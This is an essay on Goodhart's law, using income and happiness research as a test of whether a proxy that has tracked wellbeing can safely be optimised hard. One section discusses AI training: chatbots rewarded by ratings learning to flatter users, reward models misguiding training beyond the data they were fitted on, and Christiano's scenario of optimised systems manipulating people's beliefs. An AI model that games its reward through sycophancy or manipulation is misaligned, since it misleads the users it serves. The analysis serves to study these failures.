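# Does a proxy's past correlation with wellbeing justify optimising it hard? Income and happiness as a test case

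## The inference from correlation to objective

People with higher incomes tend to report better lives than people with lower incomes, and people in rich countries tend to report better lives than people in poor ones. This seems to imply that a government that wants its citizens to live better should raise their incomes as far as it can. Schools apply the same reasoning to examination marks and learning, doctors to blood pressure and survival, and companies that build AI systems to users' approval and users' benefit. In each case, people notice that a measure has correlated with something that matters, and conclude that improving the measure will bring more of what matters. Income and happiness are a good test of this reasoning because economists and psychologists have studied the pair for half a century.

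A few terms keep the argument straight. The *target* is what one actually wants more of, here people's wellbeing. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target, such as income or user approval. An *objective* is the quantity that someone sets a policy, an organisation or an AI system to maximise. The inference takes a proxy and makes it the objective, and its whole support is a correlation. For a proxy $X$ and a target $Y$, the usual summary is the correlation coefficient:

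$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive when above-average values of $X$ tend to come with above-average values of $Y$. Dividing by the two standard deviations keeps the result between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means every case lies on a rising straight line, while 0 means there is no straight-line relation. With a correlation of 0.5, a straight-line prediction from the proxy accounts for a quarter of the variance in the target (0.5² = 0.25).

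The coefficient describes only the cases that went into it. The range and mix of those cases is the *reference distribution*. In a household survey, it covers the people surveyed, their incomes, and the usual ways they came by them. *Optimising hard* means pushing a proxy far beyond the values in the reference distribution, or raising it by means that did not occur there. Multiplying everyone's income by fifty would be an example of the first, and rewriting the accounting rules so that incomes look larger would be an example of the second. A promotion that takes someone from $40,000 to $50,000 a year is neither, because such promotions are ordinary events in the data.

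### Goodhart's law

Central bankers ran into the trouble with this inference in the 1970s. They wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so many of them began to aim at the quantity of money instead. There are several ways to count money (cash alone, cash plus bank deposits, and so on), and each country tended to pick the count that had so far moved most steadily with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Her "target" is an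 objective in the sense defined above.)

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the central banks had chosen. Luck may explain part of that, since whichever measure looks steadiest over a short record probably looks that way partly by chance. But Goodhart also describes two ways in which control itself does damage. People who face a new rule have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities, once they have announced a figure, have a reason to show that they hit it, even if that means ignoring manipulation of the result.

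Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and later writers have identified several distinct mechanisms behind it. The law gives a reason to doubt that a proxy that has correlated with wellbeing will make a good objective, but it doesn't predict how hard a particular proxy can be optimised before the correlation fails.

### What the surveys measure

In philosophy, wellbeing is what is ultimately good for a person. On most views, wealth does not qualify. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives it as the standard example of something valuable only as a means. Wellbeing can't be measured directly, so researchers ask people about it in different ways. The OECD's survey guidelines (2025) distinguish between how people evaluate their lives, how they feel at a given time, and their sense that life is worthwhile and has meaning.

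*Life satisfaction* is a person's overall rating of their life on a numbered scale, usually from 0 to 10. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected it in national household surveys. For the Cantril ladder, a similar measure, people picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and name the step they are on. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people at random moments of the day, nowadays by phone, and ask how they feel just then. The average of a person's answers over many prompts measures *experienced wellbeing*, which is how good or bad they feel from moment to moment. In cheaper surveys, people report the previous day's emotions instead.

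A self-reported happiness score depends on two unknowns. One is *latent wellbeing*, the state the score should reflect, which nobody can observe. The other is the *reporting function*, the rule by which a person turns that state into a 6 or an 8. This rule may differ between people or change over decades, so the same feeling may produce different scores.

Philosophers also disagree about what the latent state is. For hedonists it is the balance of pleasure over pain, which experience sampling comes closest to measuring. For desire theorists it is getting what one wants. If the wants that count are those about one's life as a whole, life satisfaction is a natural measure, and *Life satisfaction theories* argues that this kind of desire theory is indistinguishable from a life satisfaction theory. Objective-list theorists believe that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are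 good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. No single survey question covers such a list. Some lists include wealth, as *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* notes, and on those lists, income measures part of wellbeing itself.

These theories bear on how income became a proxy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists turned to desires because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices reveal what people prefer and money provides a common measure. Since money helps people get what they want, whatever that is, the case for income does not depend on happiness surveys alone.

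In everyday comparisons, the choice of theory often makes little difference. The Happier Lives Institute observes that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible account, though a high income does more for life satisfaction than for momentary feeling. The theories diverge in extreme cases. Robert Nozick's experience machine would give its user any experiences they liked, indistinguishable from real ones, for the rest of their life. A hedonist has to count that as a gain, but most people recoil from it. Life satisfaction has a similar problem, since a person could reach the top of the scale by wanting only what is trivially easy to get. Neither case resembles a life in the survey data, so a statistician comparing two towns can ignore both. Someone who plans to optimise hard cannot, because strong enough optimisation will push towards such cases.

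### Five assumptions

The correlation between income and wellbeing supports "maximise income" only together with five further assumptions.

1. The relation holds at values that nobody has yet observed. If each doubling of income went with half a point more on a 0–10 scale, a person at 7 would reach the top after six doublings, and the relation could not continue beyond that.
2. The measure of wellbeing is sound. The economist Miles Kimball, in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, objects that some researchers treat survey answers as a reading of wellbeing at the moment while others treat the very same answers as a reading of a whole lifetime.
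3. The relation is causal, and runs from income to wellbeing. The OECD guidelines cite studies in which people with higher wellbeing went on to do better in the labour market, so some of the correlation may come from happier people earning more.
4. The relation holds when everyone's income rises together. A pay rise may win one family a house near a good school, but if every family in town gets the same rise, the price of the house goes up and there are still only so many houses.
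5. The relation survives selection by an optimiser. Marks go with knowledge among students who simply study, but Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that students with a strong enough incentive may also cheat, which raises the mark and teaches them nothing.

Not every policy needs all five assumptions. A small tax credit for poor households keeps incomes well inside the observed range and gives people little reason to game the statistics, so defending it requires little more than a sound measure and a causal effect. The first and fifth assumptions matter much only when someone optimises hard. Researchers have the most settled view on the second. The OECD reports a consensus that people use answer scales differently but that the data are still meaningful for policy questions. This is more reassuring about surveys that people answer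 with nothing at stake than about surveys that affect a ministry's budget.

### Training an AI system on a reward

Testing a policy's assumptions takes years of budgets and elections, but training an AI system compresses the process. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and turn it into a chatbot using reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They repeat this many times. The ratings may come from automatic checks, from people, or from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict human judgements. The developers want answers that are correct, helpful and safe, but these aims affect the result only through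 the ratings. Training therefore reinforces a habit that earns high ratings by flattering the user as readily as one that earns them by being right. OpenAI found user feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but also found that it can favour agreeable answers.

A reward model also shows how two of the assumptions can fail together. It learns from people's judgements of the responses that the chatbot gave at the time. Optimising the chatbot then changes its responses, taking them outside the range where anyone had checked the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues note that a reward function that was accurate on the original responses may then give bad guidance.

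In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, built a forecast on this weakness. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder ones behind them. To win Bob's vote for Alice, you can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, but you can't learn by trial and error whether a vote for Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. Two more of the contrasts bear directly on income and happiness. Improving someone's reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing real control over resources. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goals, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever raises the measured quantity. In his scenario, investors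 own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has an effect on the world.

The essay offers a scenario rather than data, and its examples concern both income and happiness. Recorded wealth can stop reflecting real resources, and reported satisfaction can stop reflecting a good life. If both happened at once, the correlation between the two records might stay as high as ever. A government would not avoid this problem by making life satisfaction its objective instead of income. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* (2019) applies the same worry to wellbeing indicators, especially those that consist of a single question.

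Diminishing returns to income do not, however, show that maximising income harms wellbeing. If each further dollar adds a little less but always something, maximising income still raises wellbeing, though slowly and perhaps by diverting effort from better uses. Some critics of income as an objective reach their conclusion too fast. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) cites evidence that extra income adds less and less to wellbeing beyond moderate levels, and takes this as a sign that the objectives of modern economies are systematically misaligned with human flourishing, an error that AI would then scale up. To show that the objective does harm, they would need other evidence, such as that income does not cause the wellbeing it correlates with, or that wellbeing falls once income passes some level.

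### The case for optimising proxies anyway

Defenders of the inference can point out that every usable objective is a proxy, because nobody can set a budget or train a model on wellbeing itself, only on something that a person or a machine can record. Karwowski and colleagues cite a proof that, whatever the environment and the true goal, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from exploitation. Requiring such a guarantee would rule out optimising anything. By the usual standards of evidence, a proxy that has correlated with wellbeing for decades is a better choice than one that has not.

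Proxies also fail less often than the popular version of Goodhart's law suggests. Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial decision problems, gave each a true reward, and built proxies by mixing that reward with a second, random one. They then optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. In the rest, full optimisation achieved at least as much true reward as any weaker setting. The percentage depends on how the researchers built their problems, so it doesn't estimate how likely income or user ratings are to fail as proxies, but it does show that hard optimisation doesn't always backfire. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes similar theoretical results, in which optimisation can stay useful, become useless or turn harmful, depending on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in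 the proxy's error.

Declining to optimise has drawbacks too. A finance ministry that refuses to treat income as a stand-in for wellbeing must still pass a budget, and it will base that budget on precedent, lobbying or officials' hunches. These are also imperfect guides to wellbeing, and they are harder for outsiders to check. Where people lack food and medicine, waiting for a better measure harms them. Even *Optimising for Flourishing* grants that the metrics it criticises have driven substantial material progress.

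A defender would add that people can monitor a proxy and repair it when it stops tracking wellbeing. Christiano accepts that this will work "for a while". He expects trouble only once the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to fix the proxies directly, so that the repairs themselves depend on trial and error against some other easily measured goal. The two sides disagree about whether people will still be able to tell that a proxy has failed, and still be able to change it, by the time the failure matters.

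## How happiness varies with income, and how far up

Researchers agree that Americans on moderate incomes report feeling better than those on low incomes, but they disagree about what happens at higher incomes. If happiness stops rising at some income, a government that raises incomes past that point won't make people happier. If happiness keeps rising, the benefit of raising incomes further depends on how much happiness each increase adds.

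Researchers on both sides plot happiness against *log income*, which is income on a scale where each doubling counts as an equal step. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton explain the choice in a paper that started much of the argument, *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010). A $100 raise means little to a financial executive and a good deal to someone on the minimum wage, but doubling their incomes might affect the two similarly. The simplest relation on this scale is a straight line:

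$$\text{happiness} = a + b \times \log_2(\text{income})$$

Here *b* is the number of points associated with each doubling of income. In plain dollars, the same line becomes a curve that keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The step from $20,000 to $60,000 is associated with the same gain as the step from $60,000 to $180,000, though the second step is three times as large. A graph in plain dollars therefore seems to level off even when there is no plateau. Kahneman and Deaton warn that people have often misread such graphs, but the plateau they then reported did not come from this mistake.

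### The plateau at $75,000

Kahneman and Deaton used answers from more than 450,000 US residents whom the polling company Gallup surveyed by phone in 2008 and 2009. Gallup asked yes/no questions about feelings the previous day, such as whether the person had experienced worry during a lot of the day. The researchers averaged the answers on happiness, enjoyment and smiling into one score and those on worry and sadness into another. Gallup also asked each person to rate their life on the Cantril ladder.

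The feelings scores rose with log income up to a point, but they were almost identical in the two highest income groups, $90,000–$120,000 and above $120,000. On the ladder, the top group still scored 0.23 points higher than the group below it, a gap as large as the one between that group and the next one down. Kahneman and Deaton reasoned that if the top two groups feel the same, feelings must stop improving somewhere in the group below them, $60,000–$90,000. The famous figure of $75,000 is the middle of that band. They concluded that a high income buys satisfaction with life but not happiness.

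They also warned that because their data compare different people at one time, the plateau doesn't imply that someone would be indifferent to a raise from $100,000 to $150,000. People who quoted the number rarely repeated this warning.

### No plateau in the phone reports

Matthew Killingsworth, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, used experience sampling instead. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones typically prompted them three times a day. They answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", and he converted each answer to a score from 0 to 100.

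He found no plateau in happiness. Each 2.7-fold rise in income (one unit of natural log income) was associated with 0.109 standard deviations more happiness up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. Life satisfaction also rose linearly with log income.

Killingsworth's participants were volunteers with a median age of 33, and just over a third were men. He knew of no experience-sampling study with a representative sample. He defended his own by noting that its incomes closely matched the US census, and that only a particular kind of bias would produce so straight a line. The second argument supports the line's shape better than its slope, because a bias that grew steadily with income would change the slope but keep the line straight.

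### The joint reanalysis

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to explain their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three guessed that the plateau was real but occurred only among an unhappy minority. They returned to the phone data and used quantile regression, which measures how happiness at a chosen rank, rather than average happiness, changes with income. For example, one can rank people at each income level from least to most happy, then compare the score of the person 15% of the way up across income levels.

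They fixed the possible break at $100,000, roughly the old threshold adjusted for inflation. The slopes below are in points on the 100-point scale per unit of log income; multiplying by 0.69 gives points per doubling of income.

| Position in the happiness ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15% | 1.90 | 0.34 |
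| 20% | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35% | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15–20% of people, happiness rises quickly with income up to $100,000 and then almost stops rising. From about the 25th percentile of happiness upwards, it keeps rising. At the 85th percentile, the slope is significantly steeper above $100,000 than below it, which Killingsworth and colleagues had not expected. The flattening at the bottom and the acceleration at the top, averaged together, help to produce the straight line that Killingsworth had found.

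Killingsworth and colleagues attribute the original plateau to a *ceiling effect*, in which too many people get the top score for a scale to tell them apart. Gallup's questions were yes-or-no, so someone who enjoyed a lot of yesterday gave the same answer as someone who was blissful all day. In Gallup's high-income groups, the average score for positive feelings was already 89% of the maximum. Killingsworth and colleagues compare such questions to a dementia test that nearly every healthy patient passes, so that it measures the severity of dementia but not intelligence. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, and they were right that it stops falling at around $75,000 but wrong to extend this finding to happy people.

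*Economic development and emotional well-being*, a 2026 study of 33 European countries, measured feelings with several graded questions and found that they were clearly associated with national income. The study suggests that cruder measures may partly explain the weaker links found in earlier work.

The flat part of the pattern doesn't establish Killingsworth's claim, quoted in Fortune (2025), that "if you're rich and miserable, more money won't help", because his data don't follow anyone as they get richer. The people at the 15th percentile of happiness among those earning $50,000 and among those earning $300,000 are different people, and may be unhappy for different reasons. The joint paper suggests that heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression may be among the miseries that remain at high incomes, which is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

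### Two later readings of the same data

The joint paper had taken its $100,000 threshold from the earlier study. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2024), the econometrician Mikkel Bennedsen instead estimated the threshold from the data, trying different break points and keeping the one that left the smallest squared errors. The best break fell between $175,000 and $250,000. With the threshold at $200,000, happiness was flat above it at all five points he examined in the happiness ranking, for the happiest people as well as the unhappiest.

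So happiness may still plateau, but at a higher income. The evidence above $200,000 is thin, though. About 9% of the sample, some 3,000 people, had incomes that high, and the researchers had grouped them into three brackets, valued at $250,000, $400,000 and $625,000. If happiness rises by 1.2 points with each doubling of income, as a calculation below suggests, people in the highest of these brackets would be expected to score only 1.6 points out of 100 above those in the lowest, a difference that is hard to distinguish from zero. Bennedsen's model also allows happiness to jump at the break, so happiness could be flat above $200,000 and still be higher there than at $150,000. He asks for more research before anyone draws a definite conclusion.

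In *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (2025), the economists Monica Capra and Thomas Kniesner draw the opposite conclusion from the joint paper. They compare fairly happy people on high incomes with less happy people on low ones. At the 70th percentile of happiness, the slope above $100,000 is 1.92. At the 30th percentile, the slope below $100,000 is about 1.3. They infer that extra income raises happiness more for the happy rich than for the unhappy poor. Regulators, they conclude, cannot count on raising total happiness by shifting income from the first group to the second.

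The inference fails because the slopes are per unit of log income, whereas a transfer is in dollars. The gain from one more dollar is the slope divided by the person's income. An extra $1,000 goes with about 0.027 points for someone on $50,000 (1.33 ÷ 50) and about 0.010 points for someone on $200,000 (1.92 ÷ 200). By Capra and Kniesner's figures, the dollar is worth nearly three times as much to the poorer person. A real transfer would produce these gains only if income causes the happiness.

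### How much a doubling is worth

The plateau dispute is about a small effect. In the phone data, the correlation between average happiness and log income is 0.09. Squaring it gives 0.008, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variance in happiness between people. For life satisfaction, Killingsworth found a correlation of 0.17, so income accounts for less than 3% of the variance.

Killingsworth and colleagues put the difference in median happiness between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 at about five points on the 100-point scale. Going from the first income to the second takes just over four doublings:

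$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{250{,}000}{15{,}000}\right) \approx 4.06, \qquad \frac{5}{4.06} \approx 1.2 \text{ points per doubling}$$

The curve predicts that a tenfold rise in income, which is 3.3 doublings, adds about 4 points. The predicted gain is the same from $20,000 to $200,000 as from $200,000 to $2 million, though only the first range lies well inside the data. Multiplying everyone's income by fifty would add about 7 points. A gain of 20 points would take nearly 17 doublings, or an income roughly 100,000 times as large. These figures are rough, and the slopes at the 30th percentile are a little lower, between 0.8 and 0.9 points per doubling.

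We can use the same numbers to estimate how much the happiness of rich and poor people overlaps. If happiness follows a bell curve with the same spread at both incomes, a randomly chosen person from a household on $250,000 would be happier than one from a household on $15,000 about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if happiness did not vary with income.

Income's effect on daily mood is small but not negligible, since most other circumstances have small effects too. In the Gallup data, a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, twice as much as being married, and less than a third as much as having a headache. The slope also varies between people, and Killingsworth estimates that it is more than four times as steep among those who say money is important to them as among those who say it isn't. People's sense of control over their lives statistically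 accounted for 74% of the link between income and experienced wellbeing. If control is what matters, a higher income that doesn't increase it may raise happiness less than the curve predicts.

### Why countries line up and people do not

The relation looks far stronger between countries than between individuals. Our World in Data's *People in richer countries tend to say they are more satisfied* plots recent national averages of life satisfaction against GDP per person. Countries such as Finland and Norway average roughly 7 to 8 out of 10, and Afghanistan and Burundi roughly 2 to 4. The countries lie along a recognisable line, whereas individuals would be widely scattered.

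Much of the contrast is arithmetic. A person's answer reflects their health, their marriage, their temperament and what happened that morning. Averaging thousands of answers cancels most of this out, because people with good luck offset people with bad luck, but it leaves the part that goes with income. If researchers sort people by income into equal groups of *n* and correlate the group averages, a correlation of *r* between individuals becomes approximately:

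$$r_{\text{groups}} = \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r^2)/n}}$$

Killingsworth's 33,391 people fell into 15 income brackets, an average of about 2,200 people in each. Putting *r* = 0.09 and *n* = 2,200 into the formula gives a correlation of 0.97 between income and happiness for the bracket averages. This is why his graph shows an almost perfect line even though income explains less than 1% of the differences in happiness between people. Averaging removes the scatter around the line but leaves the slope the same, so it doesn't mean that income matters more to anyone.

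Happiness rises more steeply with income across countries than across individuals. Across individuals worldwide, doubling a person's income goes with about 0.3 more points on the 0–10 ladder, other things equal, according to *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (2026). Across countries, The Economist's *Economic growth does not guarantee rising happiness* reports that doubling GDP per person goes with about 0.7 more points. Gallup reports that each doubling adds about the same amount in rich countries as in poor ones. A resident's own income can't account for the extra 0.4 points. Rich countries also tend to have better hospitals and less corrupt officials, which benefit people whatever they earn.

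The correlation across individuals is weak, so you can predict very little about how happy someone is from their income. The correlation across countries is strong enough to guess a country's average happiness confidently from its GDP. But it doesn't show how much happier a resident would be after a raise, and inferring that from national averages is known as the ecological fallacy. It also doesn't show how much happier a country would become if its economy grew, since Norway differs from Burundi in much besides GDP.

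Even the correlation between countries' income and happiness depends on the survey. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) compares Gallup's ladder scores with answers to a life satisfaction question in the latest World Values Survey, which covers 40% of the same countries. The Gallup scores correlated very strongly with log income. The World Values Survey scores had no significant relation to it, mainly because more of the poor countries in that survey reported high satisfaction.

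### The very rich

The phone study provides little evidence about very high incomes, since only 1.2% of its participants had household incomes above $500,000. Killingsworth therefore compared its participants' life satisfaction with that of two wealthy groups from older surveys, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), he reports that the wealthy were significantly more satisfied than people earning over $500,000, and that the gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, low earners averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale and the wealthiest groups close to 6.

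A gap nearly three times as large is roughly what a logarithmic curve predicts, so it need not mean acceleration. Income doubles about twice between $20,000 and $75,000, and seven times between $75,000 and $10 million.

The two wealthy samples are also unusual in ways that matter. The 49 people come from *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (Diener, Horwitz and Emmons, 1985). The researchers wrote to 100 people on the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, chosen partly because their addresses could be found, and about half replied. They drew a comparison group from telephone directories in the same places. The average age was 66 in the wealthy group and 46 in the comparison group. The rich reported being happy 77% of the time and the others 62%. Yet 37% of the rich were less happy than the average person in the comparison group, and one man with an enormous self-made fortune could not remember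 ever having been happy. The rich reported fewer negative feelings, but their lead in positive feelings was not statistically significant.

*The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) has the larger sample, drawn from a survey that a financial institution commissioned of people in 17 countries with a net worth of at least $1.5 million. Only a quarter of them were American. More than a third had a personal income below $50,000, so a curve based on income would not predict unusual satisfaction for them. Within the sample, average satisfaction varied little across the bands of wealth, from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7. People with incomes above $1 million were slightly less satisfied than those with incomes below $50,000.

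This fits poorly with the idea of a single curve that rises from the poor to the billionaires. The big jump in satisfaction appears between surveys, which differ in date, country and recruitment method. The only survey of wealthy people large enough to show a slope of its own shows hardly any. The results are still evidence against a sharp fall in satisfaction at great wealth, and probably against the view that people on $75,000 are already near the maximum. But they cover only life satisfaction, and Knowledge at Wharton notes that neither wealthy group answered questions about moment-to-moment feelings, which were the subject of the plateau dispute.

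### High satisfaction with little money

At the other end of the income range, some very poor communities report high life satisfaction, even though poor countries tend to have low national averages. In the 2022 World Happiness Report, no country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5 on the ladder. Galbraith and colleagues looked for exceptions outside the industrial economies, interviewing 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries. The communities they studied live largely by farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and many are Indigenous. Average life satisfaction across the sites was 6.8 out of 10, although estimated income at most of them was below $1,000 per person a year. Farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala averaged 8.6, riverside communities on the Juruá in Brazil 8.4, and farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, 5.1.

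The incomes are guesses, because only 64% of households had received any cash during the study. The researchers priced goods such as machetes, phones and motorbikes, and assumed that a household's yearly income equalled the value of what it owned, which probably overstates income. A more serious problem is that they asked about life satisfaction, which tends to draw higher answers than the ladder question Gallup uses. In the latest World Values Survey, satisfaction answers were about one point higher than Gallup's ladder answers for the same countries. Subtracting one point from the 6.8 leaves 5.8, which is still above every poor country in the Gallup data, though the right correction may be larger at low incomes.

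In these villages, satisfaction rose with log income at a slope similar to Gallup's, but from a much higher starting level. Household wealth alone explained 5% of the differences in satisfaction between individuals. Accounting for which village each person lived in raised the share explained to 35%, and household wealth then no longer added anything significant.

Other fieldwork has found mixed results. *Happy without money* (2021), a study of communities that use little cash in two countries, found the highest satisfaction where people used money least. In *Happy just because*, which covers three Indigenous societies, average satisfaction was only slightly above neutral, and people in all three explained their answers partly by their health. A satisfying life is possible with little money, but not guaranteed.

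The Gallup curve describes societies where people buy most of what they need. A planner who applied it to a fishing village would expect the villagers to be more satisfied if they moved to a town with several times the cash income. But if the village is one of those with an average life satisfaction of 8, and the town is typical of a country that averages below 5.5, the move could raise their income and leave them less satisfied.

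## How the choice of wellbeing measure changes the answer

If we say that each doubling of income goes with 0.7 more points on the ladder, we treat every point as the same amount of wellbeing, which survey answers don't guarantee. If someone answers 7 this year and 8 next year, and uses the scale the same way both times, their life has presumably got better. How much better depends on their reporting function. Moving from 9 to 10 may take a much larger improvement than moving from 4 to 5.

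Averaging life satisfaction scores makes sense only if the distances between points on the scale are meaningful. *A Happy Probability* (2024) gives the example of the World Happiness Report, which put Finland first in 2023 with an average of 7.8. If the scores gave only an order, nobody could average them to find out which country was most satisfied. Anyone who makes average life satisfaction an objective also assumes that the distances are meaningful.

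### A ranking that flips

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that surveys of this kind almost never reveal which of two groups is happier on average. A made-up example shows the basic mechanism. Two towns answer a question with three possible answers:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 10% | 20% |
| Pretty happy | 70% | 45% |
| Very happy | 20% | 35% |
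| Average if the answers count as 1, 2, 3 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| Average if the answers count as 1, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

With equal steps, B is happier. If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is twice as large as the next one, A is happier. The change from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, 4 is a *monotonic transformation*, which means that it alters the distances between the answers but keeps their order. Writing $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ for the values of the three answers, a town's average is:

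$$h_1 + (h_2-h_1)\times\text{share at least pretty happy} + (h_3-h_2)\times\text{share very happy}$$

B has 15 percentage points more people who are very happy, but 10 points fewer who are at least pretty happy. B therefore has the higher average happiness only if the step up to "pretty happy" is less than 1.5 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

Bond and Lang take the argument further in a draft released under the same title (Bond and Lang, 2016). In their example, 20% of group A choose the least happy of three answers, 60% the middle one and 20% the happiest. In group B, the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%. B has fewer unhappy people and more very happy ones, so no set of values for the three answers can put A ahead. But people who give the same answer aren't all equally happy, and researchers often allow for this by fitting a bell curve of latent happiness to each group's answers.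 If the borders between the answers are set at 0 and 1, A's curve has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and B's has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Because B's curve is wider, its lower tail reaches further down, and below the 13th percentile people in B are less happy than people at the same rank in A.

A transformation that stretches the low end of the scale gives this tail more weight. Bond and Lang replace latent happiness $X$ with $-e^{-cX}$, where a larger $c$ means more stretching. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new average is:

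$$-e^{-c\mu+\frac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2}$$

A wider spread lowers this average. In the example, A overtakes B once $c$ exceeds about 1.75. At that value, each unit of latent happiness counts for only about 17% as much as the unit below it.

Two such curves always cross unless their spreads are exactly equal, which practically never happens in large samples. Some transformation therefore nearly always reverses the ranking. In a companion paper, Bond and Lang (2018) replicated nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox, the observation that richer people and countries are happier at a given time, but long-run growth in income and in happiness are not meaningfully related. They report that plausible transformations reverse the standard results, and in their draft they call it "premature to rely heavily on measures of subjective well-being to guide policy".

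All of this holds even if people judge their feelings correctly and use the scale in the same way. Correlations can't settle the distances between levels of happiness either. Bond and Lang point out that test scores correlate with many later outcomes, yet researchers accept that scores give only an order of achievement. Researchers could fix the distances by tying happiness to an outcome such as the risk of suicide, but another outcome might imply different distances. They could also rule out implausible transformations of the scale, but what seems plausible depends partly on how much an extra dollar matters to a rich person, which is one of the things people hoped to learn from happiness surveys.

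### What a reversal requires

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept that reversals can happen and work out when. Their condition generalises the example of the two towns. Assigning new values to the answers can reverse the effect of income only if higher income goes with more people above some borders on the scale and fewer people above others.

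In the United States between 1973 and 2006, as GDP per person rose, the share of "not too happy" people shrank, but the share of "very happy" people shrank about twice as fast. If the steps between the three answers are equal, average happiness fell slightly, by an amount that Kaiser and Vendrik could not distinguish from zero. The fall becomes a rise if the step from "not too happy" to the middle answer is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from there to "very happy", and they grant that people might use a three-point scale like that. But even if the upper step is zero, the rise is not statistically significant.

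If an effect has the same sign at every cutoff between answer categories, only differences among people who gave the same answer, far out in the tails of the happiness distribution, can reverse it in the way Bond and Lang describe. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals "highly speculative" because nobody observes those differences. Bond and Lang would reply that the spread of answers across the categories is evidence about the tails. That is true only if happiness is distributed roughly like the curve they fit, and we can't tell from the surveys whether it is.

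The transformations needed to reverse a result become hard to believe on longer scales. Germany's main household survey asks about life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Kaiser and Vendrik consider a transformation that makes each step about 2.7 times as large as the one below, so the step from 9 to 10 is more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Most of the reversals in their German analysis would need an even stronger transformation. They found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

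Comparing medians avoids the problem, because the person in the middle of the ranking stays there however much wellbeing each step on the scale represents. But a government that maximised the median could ignore the people with the lowest wellbeing.

### How evenly people space the scale

*A Happy Probability* argues that researchers should ask how close the scale is to equal steps, because small departures may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, set out to measure this. Their cost measure, $C$, compares how uneven the gaps between neighbouring answers are with how uneven they could possibly be:

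$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation of the gaps}}$$

$C$ is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The ranking of the two made-up towns reverses at $C = 0.2$, and the American trend changes sign at about $C = 0.36$.

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each person then saw a line with a slider for each possible answer, and moved the sliders until the distances between them matched what they had meant by the numbers. The sliders started in random positions so the layout did not suggest equal spacing. Beforehand, participants had to reproduce an uneven pattern to show they understood the task.

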